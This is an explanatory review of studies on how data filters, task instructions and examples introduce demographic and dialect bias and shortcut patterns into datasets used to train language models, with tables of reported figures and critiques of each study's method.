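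In early trials of DALL·E 3, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI says that DALL·E 2 had similar tendencies, and it does not report a comparison with a model trained using the old filters, so these results do not establish overcorrection. OpenAI responded post hoc by having ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to describe a wider range of people. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes where the user had not asked for any.

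### The word list behind C4

Text filters can also remove more content related to some groups than others. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages used to train several large language models. One of its filters deletes every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, such as "porn", "sex" and various slurs. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

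Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its word-list filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. To see whose English it removed, they used a program trained on tweets and US census data to recognise varieties of English associated with different groups.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the word list | Share of the remaining pages |
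|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list removed African American English at almost seven times the rate of White-aligned English. But working backwards from the table shows that African American English made up only about 0.11% of pages before the list was applied, so the list is not the main reason it is so rare in C4. Other causes might include C4's earlier filters, the makeup of the web itself, or the use of a program that learned from tweets and failed to recognise the dialect in longer texts.

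Many of the removed pages were not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 by topic, and only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine, science and law. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

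Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists in this way, and expect models trained on the filtered data to work less well for people from minority groups. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it by training models on data filtered with the list and on data left unfiltered.

### Do the models change?

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained the same 1.4-billion-parameter language model on C4 and on three filtered versions of it. C4 had already been filtered with the word list. For the additional filtering, they scored each document with Perspective API, a tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic.

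The table shows how often a model's 25 attempts to continue a harmless text included at least one that Perspective API rated as toxic. It also shows each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text.

| Documents removed | Share of data kept | At least one toxic passage | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
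| Toxicity score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Toxicity score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Toxicity score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The filters reduced toxicity but created a gender gap. The model trained on the full data predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, loss rose more on the sentences about women. It also rose more on text about minority ethnic groups than on text about European Americans. The largest increase was for Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted text about them best.

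The filters widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering raised the first loss more than the second.

These results are stronger evidence than a count of removed pages, but they come from very strict filters. Only 0.6% of C4 documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, yet even the mildest filter removed 15% of the data. A filter that removed only the documents most likely to be toxic might have much smaller side effects. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random sample of C4 of the same size as the filtered data, so some of the extra loss may come from having less data.

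Serious bias can also have little effect on loss. Welbl and colleagues show this with a filter that screens a model's output instead of its training data. If the filter lets through at least a fraction ε of every kind of text, it can increase the loss per token (a word or part of a word) by at most −ln(ε) / n for a document of n tokens. Suppose it blocks all but one in 100 million texts about female actors. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the loss then rises by at most 18.4 / 1,000 = 0.018, even though the filtered model almost never produces such a text. A small gap in loss is therefore poor evidence that there is no bias, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

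Automatic toxicity scores can also mislead. After the strictest filtering, Perspective API still rated the model's continuations of tweets in African American English as more toxic than its continuations of tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference and judged that filtering had reduced toxicity for both. Among passages the tool rated as probably toxic, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% to 30.2%. A likely reason is that filtering had removed much of the real abuse and left mostly false alarms.

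Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2, an earlier language model. They tested four ways of reducing toxicity, only one of which changes the training data, by further training the model on harmless comments. Their clearest figures are for one of the other three, which steers the model as it generates text. This method multiplied perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

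Xu and colleagues report that the extra training also worsened predictions of minority language more than predictions of other language. But they compared the trained model with the original GPT-2, not with a copy trained on the same number of unfiltered comments. Some of the change may therefore come from training on online comments and testing on tweets, although this alone would not explain why predictions worsened more for one group's tweets than for another's.

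They trace the problem to the examples used to train toxicity classifiers. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless phrases for abuse. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in them unusually often. A classifier can then treat dialect or an identity word as a sign of toxicity, and a developer who filters training data with it passes the error on to the next model.

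### Filtering can also reduce stereotypes

By contrast, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that filtering reduced bias. They trained small language models from scratch on about 100 million words of text, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly lowered the model's preference for stereotypes on a combined score from two standard tests, but made its language skills slightly worse.

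They also trained a model after removing the same number of non-toxic sentences. Its language skills declined by a similar amount, but its preference for stereotypes did not fall as much. The improvement therefore came from removing toxic text, not just from having less data. Welbl and colleagues' experiment had no such control.

Trhlik and colleagues also tried having a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely instead of removing them. This reduced stereotyping surprisingly little, perhaps because the larger model introduced its own biases.

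These findings are compatible with those of Welbl and colleagues. A model can become less likely to prefer a stereotype and also become worse at predicting tweets in African American English. Neither experiment measured both effects, and a combined stereotype score can hide an increase in bias against one group when bias against others decreases.

### Other filters remove other people

The direction of the imbalance depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They identified the people using Wikidata, an open database, and grouped them by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows five of the filters, and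 its last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
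| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The C4 word list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men, but it removed so little overall that women's share of the mentions barely changed. A quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a chosen set of good ones, caused the largest shift by raising women's share.

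Part of the extra removal of women comes from the filters removing material they were meant to remove. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that was not one of the most common occupations before filtering. This fits OpenAI's first suspected cause, that women appear more often in sexual material. It also means the effect on a particular profession can be much larger than the effect on women as a whole.

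A filter that favours women on one measure can still disadvantage other groups. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), quality filters trained on Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit tend to select text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough performed best with no quality filter. That result is about performance, not bias, so it doesn't show that models trained on unfiltered data are fairer.

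Filters that don't target harmful content can also change who appears in image data. DataComp is a public project for building collections of captioned pictures, and one of its standard filters keeps the 30% of pictures that best match their captions according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues applied this filter to 12.8 million pictures. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures showing a single face, a commercial face-analysis program classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%.

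The filter also removed captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" more often than captions that mentioned other identities, and it favoured English and other Western languages. The results for race were more mixed. Pictures of people the researchers' method classified as Asian were the most likely to be removed, followed by those classified as white, Latino and Black.

Hong and colleagues note that these differences don't prove that CLIP treats the groups differently when the pictures are otherwise similar, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with poorer captions. They also did not train models on the data, so their results show how filtering changed the dataset, but not whether it changes the images a model generates.

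### Newer audits and their limits

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters on web pages collected in 2024. The C4 word list flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%), because it lacks terms aimed at transgender people.

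These percentages are so high because they include only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They do not measure how much text about each group a filter would remove from the web, and they can differ between groups even when the filter flags both at the same rate. Suppose the word list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about women and 10 of 1,000 about men, while the other filters flag 2 more about women and 10 more about men. The word list then accounts for 83% of the flagged sentences about women and 50% of those about men.

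Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' overall error rate. The students also gave conflicting reasons. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work for objectifying women, but keep others so that sex workers would remain visible in the data.

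Figures for C4 may not apply to newer collections, which often use other filters. For example, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a first filter that rejects pages by their web address, using a list of 4.6 million sites and a score for suspicious words in the address. Someone would have to repeat the comparison for each new filter, and outsiders often can't. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now rarely publish their filtering programs or the results. C4 is an exception, since anyone can download it with or without its word-list filter applied.

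## Studies of people who write and revise task instructions

Bias can enter a dataset before any filtering, through the instructions that tell people what to write. Many of the datasets used to train and test language models are written by crowdworkers, people recruited online and paid by the item. They usually get a short description of the task and a few examples, and they can easily copy the form of an example along with its point.

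### How examples shape the data

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this instruction bias in 14 English datasets, mostly question-answering ones. They read the examples in each dataset's instructions, chose the most common pattern of two or more words, and searched the finished data for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the items crowdworkers wrote.

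One of the datasets, QUOREF, tests whether a model can work out who or what a word such as "she" refers to. Four of the 11 examples (36%) in its instructions ask for a name, with openings such as "What is the name". The pattern is more common in the finished dataset, where 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions ask for a name in this way.

The averages are rough. The 72.7% figure includes one dataset, MC-TACO, five times, once for each type of question it contains, and all of its examples fit the pattern for their type. Including it only once would lower the average to about 65%. In four other datasets, the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is a normal way to begin a question in English. On the other hand, Parmar and colleagues counted only one pattern per dataset, so they will have missed others. They acknowledge that nobody has a collection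 of naturally occurring questions of this kind to compare the datasets with.

### The effect on model scores

Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the datasets, using either all the training questions or only those with the pattern. The table shows the results for QUOREF with two sizes of T5, a language model from Google. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct answer.

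| Model | Training questions | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5 | Only those with the pattern | 85.9 | 66.0 |
| Smaller T5 | All | 86.7 | 73.1 |
| Larger T5 | Only those with the pattern | 92.1 | 81.1 |
| Larger T5 | All | 92.1 | 81.1 |

(The larger model's published scores are identical in both conditions, which may be a copying mistake.)

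Most of QUOREF's test questions have the pattern, so a developer who looks only at the overall score will overestimate how well the model handles questions without it. But these results don't show how much of the gap comes from the instructions. Questions that ask for a name may be easier, which would explain why a gap of 13.6 points remains after the smaller model has trained on everything.

Difficulty can't explain the results for DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic or counting. The pattern in DROP is "How many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on them and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9, so the other questions were no harder once the training data included some like them. However, almost any model will do badly on kinds of question missing from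 its training data, and the real DROP dataset contains many questions of both kinds.

Across all seven datasets, the smaller models trained on all the training data scored 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the others. The larger models, which Parmar and colleagues tested on six datasets, scored 54.8 and 53.4. Instruction bias therefore inflated scores only slightly on average, and less in the larger models, which are still far smaller than current models.

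### Writing without examples

Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples cause the patterns by asking ten graduate students to write questions from two sets of instructions, one with examples and one without. Each student wrote five questions for each task, so each percentage below probably describes 50 questions.

| Task and old pattern | Instructions | Questions with the old pattern | Number of different patterns |
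|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last ("How long") | With examples | 68% | 4 |
| How long events last ("How long") | Without examples | 38% | 10 |
| What a word refers to ("What is the name") | With examples | 32% | 5 |
| What a word refers to ("What is the name") | Without examples | 8% | 9 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that people copy the examples, since the examples were the only deliberate difference between the two sets of instructions. But the examples are not the only cause. Without them, 38% of the questions about duration still began with "How long", presumably because that is the obvious way to ask.

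Parmar and colleagues don't report which pattern was most common after they removed the examples. In the second task, "What is the name" fell to 8% of the questions, which leaves 92% for the other eight patterns. If the nine patterns cover all the questions, at least one of the eight must account for 11.5% or more, so another pattern did overtake "What is the name", though it may have been far less dominant than the old one had been. In the duration task, "How long" may well have remained the most common. The greater variety suggests that removing the examples did more than replace one dominant pattern with another, but nobody trained a model on these questions, and the paper does not report whether they were as good as those written with examples.

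A developer who wants to keep examples could show each writer a different random selection from a growing pool. Parmar and colleagues recommend this but did not test it.

### How LINGO works

Arunkumar and colleagues built LINGO, a tool for revising instructions used as prompts for a language model, although the same methods could help with instructions for crowdworkers. The researchers used a public collection of 1,616 tasks in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, some correct and incorrect examples with explanations, and test items for the model to solve.

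The tool has three groups of measures:

- *Diversity* covers the length of an instruction and how many new words it contributes.
- *Similarity* covers how often words, phrases and parts of speech recur. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both. "The dog sleeps" and "the dog eats" share two of four words, so they score 0.5.
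- *Component bias* compares parts of a task with one another, for example the examples with the test items.

An author uses the tool as follows:

1. The author chooses a task from a map on which similar instructions lie close together, and LINGO finds the nine instructions most similar to it.
2. The author compares these instructions, either whole or in parts, to see where they repeat the same wording.
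3. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, attempts the test items. LINGO groups the items by how closely their words match the instruction's examples and plots the average score for each group.
4. The author checks the bias measures, then rewrites the definition or replaces an example.
5. LINGO recalculates the measures and runs GPT-3 again with the new instruction. The author can repeat the process until the bias seems low enough.

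In a demonstration by Arunkumar and colleagues, an imaginary author called Owen revises a sentence-rewriting task. Its definition is almost identical to those of three related tasks, and GPT-3 does best on test items that resemble the examples. After Owen rewrites the definition and replaces one example, the vocabulary is more varied, and both Jaccard similarity and GPT-3's score are lower. The researchers treat all three changes as improvements.

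### What LINGO's users noticed

Sixteen computer science students tried LINGO. By their own rating, seven were novices at writing instructions and nine were experts. They explored question-answering tasks for up to 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire, giving mostly favourable ratings. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that LINGO leads to instructions with less bias, but they report ratings and comments, not measurements of the participants' instructions before and after revision. They also had no comparison group revising instructions without the tool.

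Several novices worried that a change might introduce new kinds of instruction bias, and they wanted the tool to highlight biased wording as they typed. The researchers warn that instruction writers could come to depend on the highlighting and all avoid the same things in the same way.

One novice and one expert suspected that they were finding only a local improvement. LINGO compares an instruction with its nearest neighbours, which may change after a revision. A revised instruction could therefore look more distinctive among its old neighbours while repeating the wording of its new ones. Nobody measured whether the revisions created a new bias, so these remain concerns. For future work, the researchers suggest having a model ask the instruction's author for missing context and giving the model several descriptions of the same task, but they tested neither.

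### Is a lower score a sign of less bias?

LINGO is based on the idea that biased instructions make a task artificially easy, so removing the bias should lower the model's score. But a score can fall for other reasons. A novice and an expert both noticed that they could lower it by paraphrasing until "the instruction looks strange", and thought that nobody would write such an instruction in practice. Replacing a typical example with an unusual one can also lower the score, because the new example explains the task less well. In the demonstration, one of the hardest tasks for GPT-3 contained text in a language other than English, which is not evidence about instruction bias.

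Arunkumar and colleagues recognise that an instruction has to contain enough information for the model to do the task, but a lower overall score could mean that a revision made the instruction either fairer or more confusing. The scores for separate groups of items are more informative. Suppose a model scores 80% on items that resemble the examples and 50% on an equal number that do not. If a revision changes these scores to 60% and 50%, the model probably relies less on the resemblance. If it changes them to 60% and 30%, the gap is as wide as before and the instruction has probably become harder to follow. The average falls from 65% in both cases, to 55% in the first and 45% in the second. LINGO already displays the scores needed for this comparison. Asking people to do the task with both versions would be another good check, because a revision that also confuses people is not an improvement.

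Another limitation is that LINGO tests how well a model solves existing items under a new instruction, not how much instruction bias a dataset contains. To find out whether the revised instruction reduces copied patterns, researchers would have to collect new items with the old and new instructions and compare them, as Parmar and colleagues did with their students.

### Changing how people write sentence pairs

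Several experiments have made that kind of comparison, mostly with sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Crowdworkers see a first sentence and write three others: one that must be true if the first is, one that must be false and one that could be either (a "neutral" sentence). A model that sees only the written sentence should do no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. If it does better, the written sentence contains clues to the answer. This test can detect patterns nobody thought to look for, as long as they are in the written sentence itself.

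In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) compared a standard procedure with four alternatives, using a pool of 19 professional writers to collect 8,500 pairs with each procedure. The table covers the standard procedure and three of the alternatives. Its last column gives the average score on eight other language tasks for a model trained first on the pairs and then on those tasks.

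| What writers were given | Accuracy from the second sentence alone | Word most strongly tied to an answer | Average on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence and empty boxes | 57.9% | "never" (231 of 255 uses in false sentences) | 72.2 |
| A whole paragraph and empty boxes | 48.3% | "never" (49 of 67 in false sentences) | 70.3 |
| Boxes containing a copy of the first sentence to edit | 40.4% | "years" (135 of 239 in neutral sentences) | 69.6 |
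| Boxes containing a similar sentence to edit | 45.1% | "refused" (24 of 28 in false sentences) | 70.3 |

In the fourth alternative, people wrote sentences that were true of one text but not of a similar one, or false of one but not of the other. There were only two possible answers, so the figures for giveaway patterns are not directly comparable, but the average on the other tasks was also lower, at 69.2.

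Bowman and colleagues checked for untargeted patterns with a ranking that covers every word. They conclude that no strong new association replaced the link between negation and false sentences. Accuracy from the second sentence alone was also much lower, which supports this conclusion. However, they published only the top four words for each procedure, so readers cannot tell whether "years" became more predictive or was already just below the top four. They did not measure social stereotypes, which they say their changes were not designed to address.

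All four alternatives produced less useful training data than the standard procedure, and the result was the same with a second model. Bowman and colleagues suggest that open-ended instructions encourage a kind of creativity that is good for training, and that some giveaway patterns are a tolerable side effect.

### Revising the instructions every week

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested repeated revisions to task instructions. They divided 121 crowdworkers into three matched groups. One group kept the same instructions for five week-long rounds. For the other two, linguists studied the sentences written each week and revised the instructions for the next. The linguists banned the five to seven words that most gave away each type of answer, and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as reusing none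 of the first sentence's main words. One of the two groups with revised instructions could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

The first group serves as a control because it wrote the same kind of sentences over the same weeks under the old instructions. Compared with that group, the revised instructions reduced how much the second sentence gave away the answer, and the difference grew over the rounds. The average link between words and answers rose in the first group and fell in the other two. Because that average covers the whole vocabulary, the fall is evidence that writers did not simply replace the banned words with other giveaways.

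The researchers also measured sentence length, which did not differ between the groups, and tested models for three shortcuts. One is to assume that the second sentence in a pair is true if all its words appear in the first, and another is to assume this if the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. Models trained on data from the revised instructions did better on the tests for both, and the improvement was significant for a model that had already trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs.

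The same model did worse on the third shortcut, the assumption that any complete clause within a sentence is true. For example, "if the train is late, Maria will walk" does not mean that the train is late. On cases like this, both groups with revised instructions produced worse models than the group without them. Of all these experiments, this result comes closest to showing that revised instructions strengthened an untargeted shortcut. Parrish and colleagues report it in an appendix and don't investigate the cause.

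Overall, they found no improvement on sentence pairs from other sources. The linguists' time also raised the cost of each pair by 31%, or by 58.5% with the chatroom. The chatroom brought no measurable benefit.

Asking writers for more sentences can also make a known pattern in their writing more visible. *OCNLI* (2020) describes a collection of Chinese sentence pairs whose creators asked writers for three sentences of each type instead of one. Their aim was more realistic and challenging data rather than less bias. More of the answers could then be guessed from the second sentences alone. In response, the creators encouraged variety in one version of the instructions, and in another allowed a negation in only one of every three false sentences. They did not test for some other known shortcuts, because that would have required new Chinese test sets.

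Avoiding writers altogether may have a different side effect, making one answer much more common than the others. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares the standard procedure, in which people write one second sentence of each type for every first sentence, with two in which a program pairs existing sentences and people only label them. The standard procedure keeps the types balanced, but automatic pairing doesn't guarantee this.

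### Feedback while people write

*Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) presents VAIDA, a tool that gives writers feedback on each sentence before they submit it. Its index scores seven aspects of a sentence pair, including its vocabulary, its similarity to other pairs and how strongly its words are tied to one answer. Red, yellow and green lights show the writer where the problems are. AutoFix suggests replacements for influential words, and a reviewer can have another program, TextFooler, reword a weak sentence instead of rejecting it.

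In a study with 23 writers and eight reviewers, the level of unwanted patterns fell by 45.8% overall. In the round that used TextFooler, it fell by 71.7%, and scores dropped by 31.3% for BERT, 22.5% for RoBERTa (a later version of BERT) and 15.0% for GPT-3. Each round produced only 69 sentence pairs.

VAIDA measures many patterns at once, so it should detect when fixing one of the seven aspects makes another worse. But the same index both guided the writers and measured their improvement. People who see a red light until they change a sentence will produce sentences that score well, whether or not the sentences are better. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* presents VAIDA as removing patterns without accidentally creating new ones, but it reports no test for patterns outside the index. One such test would have been to train a model on the second sentences alone, though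 69 pairs per round are too few for that.

As in LINGO, the lower model scores don't prove that the revisions reduced bias. One of the published AutoFix examples changes "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill" to "A woman is organizing to rest on a treadmill". The new sentence scores slightly higher on the index, but it is worse English. If many revisions are like this, models may be failing because of the odd wording, and the revisions may have added a new pattern of unnatural word choices to the data.

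### When AI models write or label the data

Developers now often give such instructions to language models instead of crowdworkers, and the models can produce similar patterns. Proebsting (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions originally written for SNLI's crowdworkers. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair could identify the right answer 86% to 96% of the time. A later version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), also found stereotypes in the generated sentences. Neither result shows that the instructions caused these biases, because the models received only one set of instructions. The later version leaves tests with several prompts to future work.

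*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause. Researchers asked language models to generate records about offenders and varied the share of biased examples in the prompt. They trained classifiers on the generated records and tested them on real ones. As the share of biased examples rose, the gap between groups in the classifiers' predictions widened, while the classifiers' ordinary performance scores stayed stable.

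The original prompt told the models to mirror the patterns in the examples. The researchers tried a shorter prompt that dropped this request and asked only for two realistic records, but the bias still carried over. Parmar and colleagues also found that examples influenced the data people wrote without anyone asking them to imitate the examples. The result suggests that rewording an instruction is not enough if the examples stay the same.

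Wording still matters when models label data. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 language models on labelling hate speech in Bangla and found that small changes to the instructions strongly affected the labels. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that wording can change both how often a model applies a label and what the label means in practice, and that standard performance measures did not detect this bias. These results concern wording changes in general rather than revisions meant to reduce a bias, but such revisions could have the same unnoticed effects.

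Developers will probably need to make many such revisions. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that human labellers learn part of their job in training sessions, so guidelines written for them omit things that a model needs in writing. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) warn that the standard templates used to train models to follow instructions contain words that often accompany a task without being essential to it. A model may learn to rely on those words, and they propose adding further instructions to the templates to prevent this.

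## Asking for missing context and describing a task in several ways

Arunkumar and colleagues suggested having a model ask questions and writing several versions of an instruction that define the task from different perspectives, but they tested neither safeguard. Both are meant to supply what the instruction's writer left out. The researchers conjecture that advice based on a model's questions "could therefore be less likely to introduce new types of bias". For the several versions, they cite only better performance, especially on tasks with little data. The two ideas come from separate 2022 papers, neither of which measured bias.

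### How a model asks for context

Mishra and Nouri (2022), in *HELP ME THINK*, set out to help people who want a model to write something for them but don't know what to tell it. Their method has three stages:

1. GPT-3 receives a short prompt in which an expert, such as a writer of biographies, offers to ask some questions and then do the task. The prompt ends with "Question:", so GPT-3 continues with a question and an answer. The method discards the answer, adds the question to the prompt and repeats the process until the questions become repetitive or irrelevant.
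2. The user answers the questions.
3. GPT-3 receives all the questions and answers, followed by a request such as "Write a long bio about John".

They tried this on biographies, travel plans, dialogues, poems, event plans and stories. GPT-3 produced 68 questions, crowdworkers wrote 2,040 answers, and GPT-3 turned these into 180 texts. Three crowdworkers judged every question and text, and the majority decided. The crowdworkers found all 68 questions relevant and 94% of the texts free of unrelated information. GPT-3 missed at most two answers in 70% of the texts. It used every answer in only 41%, and in none of the travel plans.

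A list of relevant questions can still have gaps. None of the eight travel questions covers the destination. In the published example, the user asked for sightseeing and Gujarati food, and GPT-3 generated an eight-day tour of India. The questions can also overrepresent one topic. Of the 32 biography questions, 23 begin "What is your favorite", so the sample biography covers John's tastes more than his work.

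GPT-3 also added details that nobody had supplied. John gave his education as "Bachelor of Commerce", and GPT-3 wrote that the degree came from a prestigious university. He gave his family's origin as South Indian, and GPT-3 wrote that he was "extremely proud of his heritage". The judges counted related additions as a strength and found them in nearly all the texts where they considered the question applicable. A model's stereotypes could easily enter a text through such additions, but Mishra and Nouri did not compare the additions for different groups of people.

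### What several wordings do

The second safeguard, describing a task in several ways, goes back to *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (Puri, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). Computer science students wrote alternative instructions for 426 language tasks, an average of 4.6 per task. They had to keep the meaning of each definition, and the examples stayed the same. The new instructions are therefore closer to paraphrases than to different perspectives, and any instruction bias in the examples remains.

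The students could use automatic rewriting tools, which sometimes damaged the instructions. In one original instruction, the answer can be "a word, phrase, or even a sentence". Three of the alternatives replace "sentence" with "penalties", "punishments" and "condemnation".

Puri and colleagues trained two small language models, BART and T5, with either one instruction per task or several. Both versions of each model learned from the same number of examples. The table shows how closely BART's answers to the original instructions matched the correct ones, scored out of 100.

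| Share of examples used | Single tasks, one instruction | Single tasks, several instructions | Eight tasks together, one instruction each | Eight tasks together, several instructions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.5 | 30.2 | 15.8 | 50.4 |
| 5% | 29.8 | 68.8 | 45.1 | 56.5 |
| 10% | 29.9 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| 50% | 69.9 | 72.9 | 59.0 | 62.2 |
| 100% | 72.8 | 74.5 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

The extra instructions helped most when examples were scarce, although they made no difference on single tasks with 1% of the data. The average gains were 17 points on single tasks and 11 points on eight tasks together, though the paper reports them as percentages. BART also gained about 11 points when Puri and colleagues trained it on one set of tasks and tested it on others.

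They then estimated how many examples an extra instruction is worth. They took BART's score with several instructions and 5% of the data, calculated how many more examples a model with one instruction would need to match it, and divided that by the number of extra instructions. If the model needed 1,600 more examples and there were eight extra instructions, each would be worth 200. Their main estimate is about 200, but the estimates for different kinds of training, starting from 5% or 10% of the data, range from 58 to 460.

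Some of the gain may come from longer training. If every example appears once with each instruction, a model with eight instructions trains on eight times as many items. In another test, Puri and colleagues divided the number of examples by the number of instructions, which would make the totals equal. The model with several instructions then did worse on average than the model with one, scoring 42.2 against 48.8 on single tasks and 43.7 against 48.3 on eight tasks together. Puri and colleagues call this result competitive.

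Adding more instructions did not always improve results. On one task with all the data, BART scored 42.0 with the original instruction alone and 86.1 with six alternatives, but 53.6 with seven and 45.7 with the full set.

A model can also handle new wordings by ignoring the instruction. After training on 10% of the data with several instructions, T5 scored 78.2 on single tasks, and 78.1 when Puri and colleagues removed the task definition. They count this as robustness, but a model trained on only one task can learn what to do from the data, so it may not have been using the definition.

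*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a better test, using models that control robots. The researchers trained one copy of a model on paraphrased commands and another on the original commands for the same number of steps. In one setting, a paraphrase had lowered the success rate by 10.4 points before this training. Afterwards, it made no difference to the copy trained on paraphrases but still lowered the other copy's success rate by 10.0 points. When the researchers gave the robots wrong commands, the ones trained on paraphrases almost never completed the original task, so they were still using the commands.

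In newer language models, training on varied wordings brings modest gains. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Training on several wordings generally worked better than training on one, even when the single-wording model trained for longer. But several of the methods that used varied wordings lowered the largest Llama model's score on its worst wording. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained at 40% to 57% of performance, so a fair result with one wording is weak evidence that the model will be fair with another.

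### One instruction, both methods

In an invented example, a developer who wants more varied training data tells a model, "Write a 50-word biography of an engineer." Most of the biographies are about young men.

With the first safeguard, another model asks the developer questions before any writing begins. It could usefully ask whether the engineers should be at different stages of their careers, because a developer who is thinking only about gender might replace the young men with young women. But if the model instead asks which university an engineer attended, and the developer answers with a list of universities, the data will exclude engineers who trained as apprentices, even if the original instruction produced some. The model may also fail to ask about things it has learned to treat as normal, such as engineers living in rich countries.

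For the second safeguard, the developer adds two more wordings, "Describe an engineer's working life in 50 words" and "In 50 words, introduce an engineer to a stranger." The developer uses all three equally often, so the share of biographies with any given feature is the average of its shares under the three wordings.

| Invented data | "Write a biography" | "Describe a working life" | "Introduce to a stranger" | All three together |
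|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a birthplace | 80% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Is about a man | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Is about someone over 50 | 15% | 60% | 15% | 30% |

Mixing the wordings halves the share of biographies that begin with a birthplace, because only one wording encourages it. It doesn't affect gender, because none of the three wordings specifies it. The share of people over 50 doubles because the phrase "working life" suggests a long career, a change the developer may welcome but did not plan. Asking other people to write the alternatives would help only if they make different assumptions.

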